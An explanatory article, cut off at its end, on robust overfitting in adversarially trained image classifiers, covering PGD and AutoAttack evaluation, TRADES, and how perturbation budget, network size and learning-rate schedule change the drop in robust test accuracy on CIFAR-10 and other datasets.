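# Robust overfitting in adversarially trained networks

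## Adversarial training and how robustness is measured

Adversarial training makes neural networks harder to mislead. Ordinary image classifiers, even accurate ones, misclassify images after changes too small for a person to notice. In ordinary training, a classifier receives a labelled photograph and adjusts its weights to favour the right label. In adversarial training, an attack algorithm first alters the photograph slightly, within a fixed limit, so that the current network does badly on it, and the network then learns from the altered version. Networks trained this way are far more accurate on attacked images, but late in a long training run their accuracy on attacked test images falls. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named this effect robust overfitting. Its measured size depends considerably on how the network is trained and which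 attack is used to test it.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

A classifier takes an image *x*, which is a list of pixel values, gives each class a score, and picks the class with the highest score. If it classifies *x* correctly, an adversarial example is a second image, *x* + δ, that is close to *x* but classified incorrectly. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) give the usual definition of "close", which is that the size of the change, ‖δ‖, is at most some small number ε, called the perturbation budget. The norm ‖·‖ is the rule for measuring size.

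Most of the experiments use the l-infinity norm, which measures the largest change to any single value, with a budget of 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and software usually rescales these to run from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255, about 0.031, thus lets the attack move each red, green or blue value up or down by as much as 8 levels, so a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Each change is small, but the attack can change all 3,072 values of a 32-by-32 colour image at once.

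The l-2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A common l-2 budget is 128/255, or about 0.5. An attack could use all of it to change one value by 128 levels, or spread it evenly over the 3,072 values, changing each by about 2.3 levels. Accuracies under the two norms come from different tests, so they are not directly comparable.

### The min-max objective

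The raw class scores are called logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one. The training target is a one-hot label, which gives probability one to the true class and zero to the rest. With this label, the cross-entropy loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives the true class. The loss is 0.11 when *p* is 0.9 and 2.3 when *p* is 0.1.

Ordinary training looks for weights that make this loss small on the training images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the worst case in its place:

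$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \ell(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\, y_i)$$

Here θ is the weights, *f* the network, ℓ the loss, and *x* and *y* a training image and its label. The inner problem, the attack, is to find the allowed change to each image that gives the largest loss. The outer problem, the training, is to choose weights that keep the sum of those largest losses small. If the sum were close to zero, no allowed change could make the network misclassify a training image. This guarantee does not extend to images outside the training set.

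Nobody can solve either problem exactly for a deep network, so training alternates between them. An attack finds an approximate worst case with the weights held fixed, and then one gradient step on the weights lowers the loss on the attacked images. Mądry and colleagues justify the gradient step with Danskin's theorem. For smooth functions, the theorem implies that the gradient at the inner maximum gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Real networks don't meet the theorem's conditions, because their functions have kinks and the attack finds only approximate maxima. In the experiments, the loss on attacked training images still fell steadily.

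### Projected gradient descent

The usual attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. (The name is a little off, because the attack climbs the loss.) Under the l-infinity norm it works like this:

1. Draw a random starting change δ inside the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. Keep only its signs, and move each value by a fixed step α in the direction of its sign.
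3. Project: cut any change larger than ε back to ε, and keep pixel values within their legal range.
4. Go back to step 2 until the set number of steps is up.

A two-pixel image illustrates this. Its grey levels are *x*₁ = 120 and *x*₂ = 60, the perturbation budget is 8 levels, and the step size is 2 levels. The classifier has two classes, and its score for the correct one is *m* = 0.1*x*₁ − 0.05*x*₂ − 8, so it classifies the image correctly whenever *m* is above zero. On the clean image, *m* is 1, the correct class has probability 0.73, and the loss is 0.31.

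If the random start is (−7, +3), the image becomes (113, 63), where *m* is 0.15 and the loss is 0.62. The first step follows the signs of the loss gradient, which is about (−0.046, +0.023), and brings the total changes to (−9, +5). The −9 exceeds the budget, so the projection cuts it to −8. At (112, 65), *m* is −0.05, the loss is 0.72 and the answer is wrong, so this is an adversarial example. The gradient signs stay the same, so the second step gives (−10, +7), which the projection cuts to (−8, +7). The loss rises to 0.77. A third step would reach (112, 68), the worst point within the budget for this classifier.

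The toy classifier is linear, so its gradient signs never change. In a deep network they can change after every step, so PGD takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient each time. The older fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one large step. For the l-2 norm, each PGD step has a fixed length and follows the direction of the gradient rather than its signs. If δ then exceeds the permitted distance, the projection shrinks it back to that distance.

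PGD could get stuck at a poor local maximum. To see how often that happens, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points, but their final losses were nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD.

### A standard training run

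Most work on robust overfitting uses some version of Rice and colleagues' set-up. The dataset is CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and lorries. The network is a ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network with shortcut connections between layers; Rice and colleagues use the pre-activation variant. Some experiments instead use a Wide ResNet, which has many more channels per layer. WRN-28-10, for instance, has 28 layers and ten times the basic width.

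Training runs for 200 epochs, each a full pass through the 50,000 images. For every batch of 128 images, PGD takes 10 steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. The steps total 20/255, enough to cross the full permitted range of 16/255. The network then updates its weights once on the attacked batch. The learning rate, which sets the size of the updates, starts at 0.1 and drops tenfold at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150. A mild penalty on large weights (weight decay of 0.0005) applies throughout. PGD generates ten million adversarial examples in total, each computed for the network's current weights. The ten extra gradient computations per batch mean that an epoch takes roughly eleven times as much computation as in ordinary training.

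Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after an attack perturbs them within the budget, and this figure is hard to interpret unless the attack is named. Researchers also compute both accuracies on the training images and plot all four values against the epoch to produce the training and test curves.

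Checkpoints are copies of the network's weights saved during training. The best checkpoint is the one with the highest robust accuracy on test images, or on a validation set held out from training, and the final checkpoint is the one saved at the end of training. Because robust accuracy fluctuates from epoch to epoch, Rice and colleagues' final figure is an average over the last five epochs.

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-18 with these settings in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*. Their best checkpoint had a clean accuracy of 83.75% and a robust accuracy of 52.64% under 10-step PGD. Ordinary training of comparable networks gives a clean accuracy of around 95%, so adversarial training improves robustness but lowers clean accuracy.

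### TRADES

That price is the subject of Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They split the errors under attack into two parts: images that the network gets wrong anyway, and images that it gets right but that lie so near a decision boundary that a permitted change carries them across. Their method, TRADES, has one term for each part. With the usual choice of losses, its objective is

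$$\min_\theta \sum_i \Big[\, \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x_i)\,\|\,f_\theta(x_i+\delta)\big) \Big]$$

The first term is cross-entropy on the clean image, and it is the only term that uses the label. The second term penalizes predictions that change under attack, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. During training, PGD maximizes this divergence. It has to start from a slightly noisy copy of the image because the divergence and its gradient are both zero at the clean image.

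The weight β controls the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 on a ResNet-18, robust accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 26.53% to 50.64%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.31% to 81.72%. Later papers mostly use β = 6. With that value, a larger network, WRN-34-10, reached 84.92% clean and 56.61% robust accuracy. The earlier network of Mądry and colleagues reached 47.04% robust accuracy under the same attack.

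### Why PGD overstates robustness

When an attack fails on an image, a better attack might still succeed, so any measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true one. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, for example, had a robust accuracy of 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7-step PGD and 45.8% under 20-step PGD.

Adding steps soon stops helping, however. On Dong and colleagues' best checkpoint, going from 10 steps to 1,000 lowered robust accuracy only from 52.64% to 51.22%. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traces the problem to PGD's fixed step size, which makes the loss level off after a few iterations, often below what the attack could reach. The cross-entropy loss is a second weakness. When a network is extremely confident, *p* rounds to 1 in computer arithmetic and the gradient becomes exactly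 zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a defence by Atzmon and colleagues (2019). Dividing all its logits by a constant, which doesn't change its answers, restored the gradients and sharply lowered the measured robustness.

An attack that maximizes cross-entropy can also miss an adversarial example. In a ten-class version of an example from Robey and colleagues, one perturbation gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one rival 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each. The prediction is still correct, and the loss is 2.2. Another perturbation gives the correct class 0.49 and a single rival 0.51. The prediction is now wrong, but the loss is only 0.71, so the attack selects the first perturbation.

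AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein built to deal with these failures, runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- **APGD with cross-entropy.** This version of PGD begins with steps of twice the budget, halves them when progress stalls, and resumes from the best point so far.
- **Targeted APGD with a different loss.** The loss is a ratio of differences between logits, so rescaling the logits has no effect on it. The attack tries nine wrong classes in turn.
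- **Targeted FAB.** It looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer, again for nine classes.
- **Square Attack.** It uses no gradients at all, only random changes to the image and up to 5,000 queries to the network.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Using different attacks matters because relying on a single one can greatly overestimate robustness. One network by Pang and colleagues (2020) kept 89.48% accuracy under the first attack and 0% under the second.

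Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks and, for all but one, found lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them. Adversarially trained networks had comparatively small drops. The one by Mądry and colleagues went from 47.04% to 44.04%, TRADES from 56.43% to 53.08%, and a Wide ResNet by Rice and colleagues from 58% to 53.42%. So the conjecture about PGD was roughly right, to within a few points, for networks trained against PGD, but badly wrong for several other defences. Networks trained with one-step attacks, which need less compute, can show wider gaps. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports one with 51.31% robust accuracy under 50-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack.

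AutoAttack is now commonly used to measure robustness. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) made it the basis of a public leaderboard, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the leaderboard's standard tool. *Auto-ART* (2026) took ten CIFAR-10 entries from the leaderboard, all at a perturbation budget of 8/255, with robust accuracies from 43.21% to 70.69%. These figures are upper bounds on true robust accuracy, and *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) notes that the leaderboard lists each network's best-known robust accuracy beside its AutoAttack result.

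AutoAttack requires much more computation: a full run can take 1,900 gradient iterations per image on top of the 5,000 queries, compared with 10 iterations for the PGD attack of the standard set-up. To reduce the computation, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) drops FAB and attacks a quarter of the test images, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses 1,024 images. With 1,024 images, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Dong and colleagues use 10-step PGD for the curves over the whole training run and AutoAttack for the best and final checkpoints.

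## What robust overfitting is and what it is not

Robust overfitting happens over the course of a single training run. At some epoch, robust accuracy on the test images reaches a peak and begins to fall, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. The attack and the perturbation budget are the same for both sets of images. Let $A_{\text{train}}(t)$ and $A_{\text{test}}(t)$ be the two robust accuracies after epoch $t$, let $t^*$ be the epoch of the test peak, and let $T$ be the last epoch. Robust overfitting has occurred if

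$$A_{\text{test}}(T) < A_{\text{test}}(t^*) \quad \text{while} \quad A_{\text{train}}(T) > A_{\text{train}}(t^*)$$

The size of the effect is the drop in test accuracy, $A_{\text{test}}(t^*) - A_{\text{test}}(T)$, in percentage points.

### The CIFAR-10 curve

Rice and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues with a Wide ResNet and plotted the accuracies over all 200 epochs. Nothing looks unusual for the first 100 epochs. Robust test accuracy jumps when the learning rate first drops, at epoch 100, and peaks shortly afterwards at 56.8% under 10-step PGD. It then declines, averaging 48.6% over the last five epochs, which means the attack succeeds on about 820 more of the 10,000 test images than at the peak. The loss on attacked training images keeps falling throughout, so the decline can't be seen from the training curves alone.

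Other groups get much the same curve. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, trained a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs and found its best checkpoint at epoch 108. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), a WRN-28-10 trained for 400 epochs peaked at epoch 86. Between that checkpoint and the final one, its robust accuracy fell from 55.23% to 46.21% under 40-step PGD and from 54.57% to 44.89% under AutoAttack. The drop under AutoAttack shows that the best checkpoint's advantage was not specific to PGD. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still lists robust overfitting as a central failure mode of adversarial training.

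### Other datasets, norms and training methods

Rice and colleagues looked for the same fall on three more datasets. SVHN consists of small photographs of house numbers, CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and ImageNet has over a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes. On CIFAR-10, they also tried TRADES and one-step training with FGSM. Robust test accuracy ended below its peak in all twelve combinations. The table gives their accuracies in per cent. "Best" means the checkpoint with the highest robust test accuracy, even in the clean column.

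| Dataset | Training attack or method | Norm and budget | Robust accuracy, best → final | Change | Clean accuracy, best → final | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | PGD | l-infinity, 8/255 | 61.0 → 54.4 | −6.6 | 89.8 → 90.0 | +0.2 |
| SVHN | PGD | l-2, 128/255 | 74.8 → 73.6 | −1.2 | 92.8 → 93.0 | +0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | l-infinity, 8/255 | 56.8 → 48.6 | −8.2 | 86.1 → 86.6 | +0.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | l-2, 128/255 | 71.6 → 68.9 | −2.7 | 88.7 → 89.0 | +0.3 |
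| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | l-infinity, 8/255 | 46.3 → 40.2 | −6.1 | 86.4 → 87.6 | +1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | l-2, 128/255 | 70.8 → 68.4 | −2.4 | 89.5 → 90.1 | +0.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | l-infinity, 8/255 | 55.0 → 49.4 | −5.6 | 84.1 → 85.0 | +0.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | l-2, 128/255 | 46.4 → 41.8 | −4.6 | 84.3 → 66.1 | −18.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD | l-infinity, 8/255 | 28.1 → 21.4 | −6.7 | 52.7 → 54.1 | +1.4 |
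| CIFAR-100 | PGD | l-2, 128/255 | 43.2 → 37.5 | −5.7 | 62.5 → 60.1 | −2.4 |
| ImageNet | PGD | l-infinity, 4/255 | 37.3 → 14.5 | −22.8 | 63.0 → 49.5 | −13.5 |
| ImageNet | PGD | l-2, 76/255 | 37.0 → 5.2 | −31.8 | 59.9 → 36.8 | −23.1 |

The best robust accuracy is a maximum and the final one is an average, so random fluctuation alone would produce a small drop. But on SVHN and the two CIFAR datasets, the standard deviation of robust accuracy over the last five epochs is at most 0.66 points, far too small to explain drops of 5 to 8 points. The 1.2-point drop on SVHN under the l-2 norm is the least certain result in the table.

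On SVHN, robust test accuracy peaks before the learning rate first drops, and under the l-2 norm it peaks as early as the ninth epoch. Rice and colleagues attribute this to the lower starting rate they used on SVHN, 0.01 instead of 0.1. Robust overfitting therefore doesn't require a sudden drop in the learning rate, although on CIFAR-10 it closely follows one.

The TRADES run under the l-2 norm is weak evidence about TRADES in general. Its peak robust accuracy is 25 points below that of PGD training with the same budget, and its clean accuracy collapses. The public TRADES code has no l-2 settings for CIFAR-10, so Rice and colleagues reused the attack settings from their PGD runs. Those settings may have been a poor fit for TRADES.

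### Does clean accuracy hold up?

Clean accuracy can rise or fall during robust overfitting. In Rice and colleagues' twelve runs, it rose in eight, by 0.2 to 1.4 points, and fell in four. Descriptions of robust overfitting often say that clean accuracy is unharmed or even improves. *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022), for instance, states that the extra training raises it. Rice and colleagues write that clean accuracy degrades on CIFAR-100, but in their results it fell only under the l-2 norm and rose by 1.4 points under l-infinity.

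Even on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy falls in some set-ups and rises in others. In the 400-epoch run from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, it fell from 84.41% to 82.18%. *MEAT* (2024) compares the best and last checkpoints of a WRN-34-10 under several training methods. With TRADES, clean accuracy fell from 83.94% to 82.08%, nearly as much as robust accuracy, which fell from 55.48% to 53.19%. With MART, a variant of adversarial training that gives extra weight to misclassified images, clean accuracy rose from 83.06% to 84.66% while robust accuracy fell by 4.46 points. Leaving aside the odd TRADES run, clean accuracy moves by up to about two points either way, and the fall in robust accuracy is usually several times larger.

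On ImageNet, by contrast, clean accuracy fell by 13.5 points under the l-infinity norm and 23.1 under l-2. But Rice and colleagues started with robust networks that Engstrom and colleagues had released in 2019 and trained them further at a low learning rate. The l-infinity network started at 33.6% robust accuracy, reached 37.3% at its best checkpoint and later fell to an average of 14.5%. The curves are so noisy that Rice and colleagues smoothed them over ten epochs. In the last five epochs of the l-infinity run, the standard deviation was 8.9 points for robust accuracy and 14.3 for clean accuracy. The l-2 budget is also uncertain, because the paper gives it as 76/255, 128/255 and 3 in different places.

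These two runs show that long training can badly damage an ImageNet network, but they are poor evidence for how large the effect typically is or how clean accuracy behaves in an ordinary run. *On robust overfitting* (2023) also found robust overfitting on a reduced ImageNet with ten classes and 5,000 training images per class, where it appeared earlier in training than on the CIFAR datasets.

### Ordinary overfitting

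A model overfits in the textbook sense when it fits its training data better and better but does worse on new data of the same kind. Robust overfitting is the same pattern on attacked images. It surprised researchers because deep networks seldom show the pattern on clean images. They can often fit every training image and still do well on new ones (benign overfitting), and ordinary training usually runs for as long as possible.

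Clean test accuracy from the same run helps distinguish robust overfitting from a general decline in performance. If clean and robust accuracy fall together, the network may just be getting worse at recognizing images, which need have little to do with the attack. When Rice and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with PGD and the l-infinity norm, it lost 8.2 points of robust accuracy but gained half a point of clean accuracy, so a general decline can't explain the loss. The test doesn't rule out a general decline in their ImageNet runs, where both accuracies fell steeply.

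### A large gap without a fall

Researchers knew before 2020 that adversarially trained networks do much better on attacked training images than on attacked test images. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 until it classified essentially the whole training set correctly under attack. On test images, its clean accuracy was about 87%, but its robust accuracy was only 47%. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, robust test accuracy was around 90% and the gap was small. Schmidt and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 result overfitting, but they were describing the size of the gap. Their 47% is close to the end of Rice and colleagues' curve, so their network was quite possibly more robust earlier in training.

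Robust overfitting is a fall in robust test accuracy as training continues. It differs from the robust generalization gap, $A_{\text{train}}(t) - A_{\text{test}}(t)$, which compares robust accuracy on the training and test images at the same epoch $t$. The gap can widen without any fall in test accuracy. If robust accuracy rises from 60% to 80% on the training images and from 50% to 52% on the test images, the gap grows from 10 points to 28 even though the network has become more robust. A plot of robust test accuracy against the epoch shows whether it peaks before the end of training. Keeping the checkpoint from that peak avoids the fall but doesn't remove any gap that already existed there.

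Some authors use the term more loosely. Li and Li (2023), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, apply "robust overfitting" to the gap between robust training error and robust test error. In their formal definition, clean test error and robust training error both shrink towards zero as the number of input dimensions grows, while robust test error stays above a fixed level. The definition doesn't refer to time, so a network whose robust test accuracy had never fallen could satisfy it. Their theorems are therefore about why the gap exists, and explaining why robust test accuracy falls during training takes a further argument. *Does Order Matter* (2026) treats high robust test error alongside low training error as one problem, and robust test performance that worsens with continued training as a separate but closely related one.

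### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, showed that training with a single FGSM step instead of PGD can work. In some configurations, however, robust accuracy under PGD fell to 0% within a couple of epochs, which they named catastrophic overfitting. One failed network ended with 85.18% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy under 50-step PGD. Starting FGSM from a random point inside the perturbation budget and using a step of 10/255 gave 83.81% clean accuracy and 46.06% robust accuracy.

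Wong and colleagues suggest that the failed networks saw too little variety in their training attacks. When FGSM starts from the clean image and takes a full step, it changes every pixel value by +ε, −ε or nothing. A network can learn to withstand changes of those sizes and remain vulnerable to everything in between. When they ran PGD on a collapsed network, it found more changes of intermediate size than on a successfully trained network, where the changes tended to be close to ±ε.

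Running PGD on the training images distinguishes catastrophic overfitting from robust overfitting. In catastrophic overfitting, accuracy under PGD collapses on the training images as well, and Wong and colleagues could detect it with five PGD steps on a single training batch after each epoch. In robust overfitting, accuracy on the training images keeps improving under the attack used in training, so detecting it requires held-out images.

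*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) defines catastrophic overfitting as a sudden jump in accuracy under the weak training attack and a simultaneous sudden drop in accuracy under a stronger attack, on both training and test images. In its experiments, this happened around epoch 13, both with FGSM and with a one-step version of another attack, DeepFool. *Subspace Adversarial Training* (2021) adds that clean accuracy on the training images collapses at the same time and the average gradient size rises sharply. The collapse in clean accuracy need not last, given that Wong and colleagues' failed networks finished with high clean accuracy.

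One-step training can suffer from either catastrophic overfitting or robust overfitting. When Rice and colleagues ran FGSM training for 200 epochs with the recommended step size of 10/255, it eventually overfitted catastrophically. A smaller step size of 7/255 prevented that, but robust accuracy under PGD still fell from 46.3% to 40.2%. Preventing catastrophic overfitting therefore doesn't prevent robust overfitting, and neither does training with PGD. *SORA* (2026) still treats catastrophic overfitting as a distinctive failure of fast, single-step training.

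### The clean-accuracy cost of adversarial training

Adversarial training lowers a network's clean accuracy more when the perturbation budget is larger. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) reports that ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 had a clean test accuracy of 95.25% after ordinary training, 92.77% after adversarial training with an l-2 budget of 0.25, and 81.62% with a budget of 1.0. Clean accuracy on the training images also fell, from 99.98% to 97.23% and then 86.03%, so the loss is not confined to new images.

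Measuring how much adversarial training lowers clean accuracy requires a second network trained without attacks, but robust overfitting can be seen by comparing two checkpoints of one adversarially trained network. In Rice and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 run, clean accuracy was already down to 86.1% at the best checkpoint, before robust accuracy began to fall. Clean accuracy then rose slightly in the later epochs.

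### A similar name in prompt tuning

Robust overfitting is easily confused with "robust generalization overfitting", a term that Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) recently introduced in *Learning What Not to Learn*, a study of models that link images and text. They studied adversarial prompt tuning, which uses attacked images to train a few input vectors for a pretrained model's text encoder and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The loss under attack fell or stayed level on new images from the classes used in training, but rose on classes absent from training. Chen and colleagues distinguish this from robust overfitting, in which the test images belong to the same classes as the training images.

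## How budget, network size and training length change the effect

Robust accuracy fell by 1.2 to 8.2 points in Rice and colleagues' runs, excluding those on ImageNet. The runs with the smallest and largest drops differ in dataset, norm, network and starting learning rate, so comparing them can't show which of these matters. Experiments that change one setting at a time are more informative.

### Perturbation budget

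Wei and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with l-infinity budgets of 2, 4, 6 and 8/255. They kept the standard set-up's 200 epochs, learning-rate drops and ten PGD steps, and made each step a quarter of the budget, so the attack could always move 2.5 times the budget in total. After its peak, robust test accuracy fell more at the larger budgets and only slightly at 2/255. Dong and colleagues plotted similar curves for PGD training and TRADES, and found no robust overfitting with either method at small budgets.

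The effect should weaken somewhat as the budget shrinks, because adversarial training with a budget of zero is ordinary training, which seldom overfits in this way. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, included a budget of zero in their sweep. They trained a WRN-28-5 on only 5,000 CIFAR-10 images for 1,000 epochs, with a low, constant learning rate and no weight decay. The effect disappeared at small budgets, even with so few images and so many epochs. They also linked the budget mathematically to a kind of label noise, and found that the effect fades when the training images are easier to classify. The three sets of curves come from different networks, training methods and amounts of data, so the dependence on budget is unlikely to be specific to one set-up.

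The trend doesn't continue indefinitely. Wei and colleagues also trained with budgets above 8/255:

| Training budget | Robust accuracy at epoch 10 | Best | Final | Fall in points | Fall as a share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 36.9% | 47.8% | 42.5% | 5.3 | 11% |
| 12/255 | 29.8% | 38.7% | 34.1% | 4.6 | 12% |
| 16/255 | 23.8% | 31.3% | 28.1% | 3.2 | 10% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that very large budgets reduce robust overfitting, but the figures are better evidence that the effect levels off above 8/255 than that it goes away. Although the loss is smaller in percentage points at the larger budgets, it is about a tenth of peak robust accuracy in all three runs. Accuracy is so much lower at the larger budgets that the test attack evidently grew along with the training attack, and a network with 31.3% robust accuracy has fewer points to lose than one with 47.8%.

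Wei and colleagues think the fall is smaller because at such budgets a network hardly learns features that several classes share. An inability to fit the training images would also limit overfitting, but it probably doesn't explain the figures in the table, since Dong and colleagues found that TRADES could still fit a training set with random labels at 16/255 on a WRN-28-10. At 32/255, neither PGD training nor TRADES came near 100% robust accuracy on the training images, and at 64/255 PGD training failed to converge.

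The l-2 results tentatively fit the same pattern. On a ResNet-18, Dong and colleagues measured a fall of 7.72 points under the l-infinity norm at 8/255 and 3.09 points under the l-2 norm at 128/255. The l-2 budget is smaller in the sense that, when spread evenly, it changes each value by far less than 8 levels, but there is no exact way to convert between the two budgets.

### Network size

Rice and colleagues varied the width of a 28-layer Wide ResNet while keeping the data, attack, schedule and number of epochs fixed. Doubling the width factor from 10 to 20, the largest their hardware could run, raised the peak robust accuracy from 56.8% to 58.2% and the final robust accuracy from 48.6% to 51.2%. The gap between the best and final checkpoints shrank from 8.2 to 7.0 points but was significant at every width they tested.

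Extra width also doesn't make up for training too long. The much smaller ResNet-18 reached 53.3% robust accuracy at its best checkpoint, about two points more than the network of width 20 had at the end of training.

Other architectures show the same fall. All the networks below were trained on CIFAR-10 with PGD and an l-infinity budget of 8/255. Only rows from the same source are directly comparable, because the test attacks differ between sources and Dong, Liu and Shang trained for fewer epochs (160).

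| Source | Test attack | Network | Best | Final | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice and colleagues | 10-step PGD | WRN-28-10 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| Rice and colleagues | 10-step PGD | WRN-28-20 | 58.2% | 51.2% | 7.0 |
| Dong and colleagues | 10-step PGD | VGG-16 | 48.52% | 43.02% | 5.50 |
| Dong and colleagues | 10-step PGD | ResNet-18 | 52.64% | 44.92% | 7.72 |
| Dong and colleagues | 10-step PGD | WRN-34-10 | 55.83% | 49.52% | 6.31 |
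| Dong, Liu and Shang | AutoAttack | VGG-19 | 42.21% | 39.12% | 3.09 |
| Dong, Liu and Shang | AutoAttack | ResNet-18 | 47.35% | 41.42% | 5.93 |
| Dong, Liu and Shang | AutoAttack | WRN-28-5 | 49.85% | 42.89% | 6.96 |
| Dong, Liu and Shang | AutoAttack | WRN-34-10 | 52.29% | 46.04% | 6.25 |

Robust accuracy falls least in VGG networks, an older design without shortcut connections, but they also have the lowest peaks and still finish last in their groups. Among the other networks, the size of the fall doesn't follow the size of the network. The WRN-28-5 falls further than the ResNet-18 despite having fewer parameters (9.1 million against 11.2 million), and the fall for the far larger WRN-34-10 is between the two. Robust accuracy rises consistently from the ResNet-18 to the WRN-34-10 at both checkpoints.

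Larger networks can reach a higher peak in robust accuracy. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports 50.80% robust accuracy for a WRN-28-10 with 36 million parameters and 52.91% for a WRN-34-20 with 186 million, under a combination of attacks about as strong as AutoAttack. Both figures come from the best checkpoint on a validation set, so they don't show how far either network's robust accuracy would have fallen after the peak.

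### Learning-rate schedule

On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy peaks just after the learning rate drops tenfold, which makes the sudden drop an obvious suspect. Rice and colleagues tested this by training a ResNet-18 with five schedules:

| Schedule | Learning rate | Epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Piecewise | 0.1, then 0.01 from epoch 100 and 0.001 from epoch 150 | 200 |
| Multiple decay | starts at 0.1 and drops by 0.01 every 50 epochs | 500 |
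| Linear | 0.1 for 100 epochs, a straight line down to 0.01 over the next 50, then 0.01 | 200 |
| Cosine | a smooth curve from 0.1 to 0 | 200 |
| Cyclic | a straight line up from 0 to 0.2 at epoch 80, then a straight line down to 0 | 200 |

The smoother schedules gave smoother curves, but they didn't prevent robust overfitting, and none of them reached the peak of the piecewise schedule. With most of them, the best checkpoint came well before the end of training, but with the cyclic schedule it came near the end. Extending the cyclic schedule to 300 epochs gave a curve of similar shape, with lower robust accuracy at both the best and final checkpoints.

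A sudden drop in the learning rate therefore doesn't cause robust overfitting, though it does seem to help the network reach a high peak in robust accuracy. When Rice and colleagues moved the first drop in the piecewise schedule to an earlier epoch, between 60 and 90, the peak was 52.6% to 53.1%, slightly below the usual 53.3%. The rate after the drop mattered more: the peak was 50.7% when the rate fell only to 0.05, 52.2% at 0.03, 53.3% at the usual 0.01 and 54.0% at 0.006. Raising the starting rate from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the peak to 49.0%. Robust overfitting followed in every variant. Differences of half a point between single runs may be noise, but the decline in the peak at high rates is too large and regular to be.

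Rice and colleagues suspect that robust overfitting begins once the learning rate is below some threshold. That would fit their SVHN runs, which started at 0.01 and overfitted before any drop in the rate. It would also fit the ImageNet network trained under the l-2 norm, whose accuracy hardly changed during further training until they lowered the rate to 0.001. But Dong, Liu and Shang later held the rate at 0.1 throughout and still saw robust overfitting in a WRN-28-5. They had also switched off weight decay, so any threshold would have to depend on other settings.

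A short training run can avoid most of the late drop in robust accuracy. Rice and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with one-step FGSM attacks for 50 epochs on a cyclic schedule, and it finished at 46.8% robust accuracy under PGD. Their 200-epoch FGSM run with the piecewise schedule peaked at 46.3% and ended at 40.2%. The short run ended about where the long one had peaked, with a quarter of the epochs. Too few epochs leave the network undertrained and too many bring back robust overfitting, so choosing the number well amounts to choosing a stopping point in advance. This result comes from FGSM training, so 50 epochs may not suit PGD training.

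The effect of the training schedule can also depend on network size. The TRADES schedule lasts 100 epochs and lowers the learning rate at epochs 75 and 90. Rice and colleagues ran TRADES with this schedule and with the 200-epoch one, on both a ResNet-18 and a Wide ResNet. Of the four combinations, only the ResNet-18 on the shorter schedule did not show clear robust overfitting, probably because training ended soon after the first learning-rate drop and the smaller network fit its training images more slowly. An experiment that finds no robust overfitting in a small network after 100 epochs is therefore weak evidence that the training method prevents it.

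### Training length and double descent

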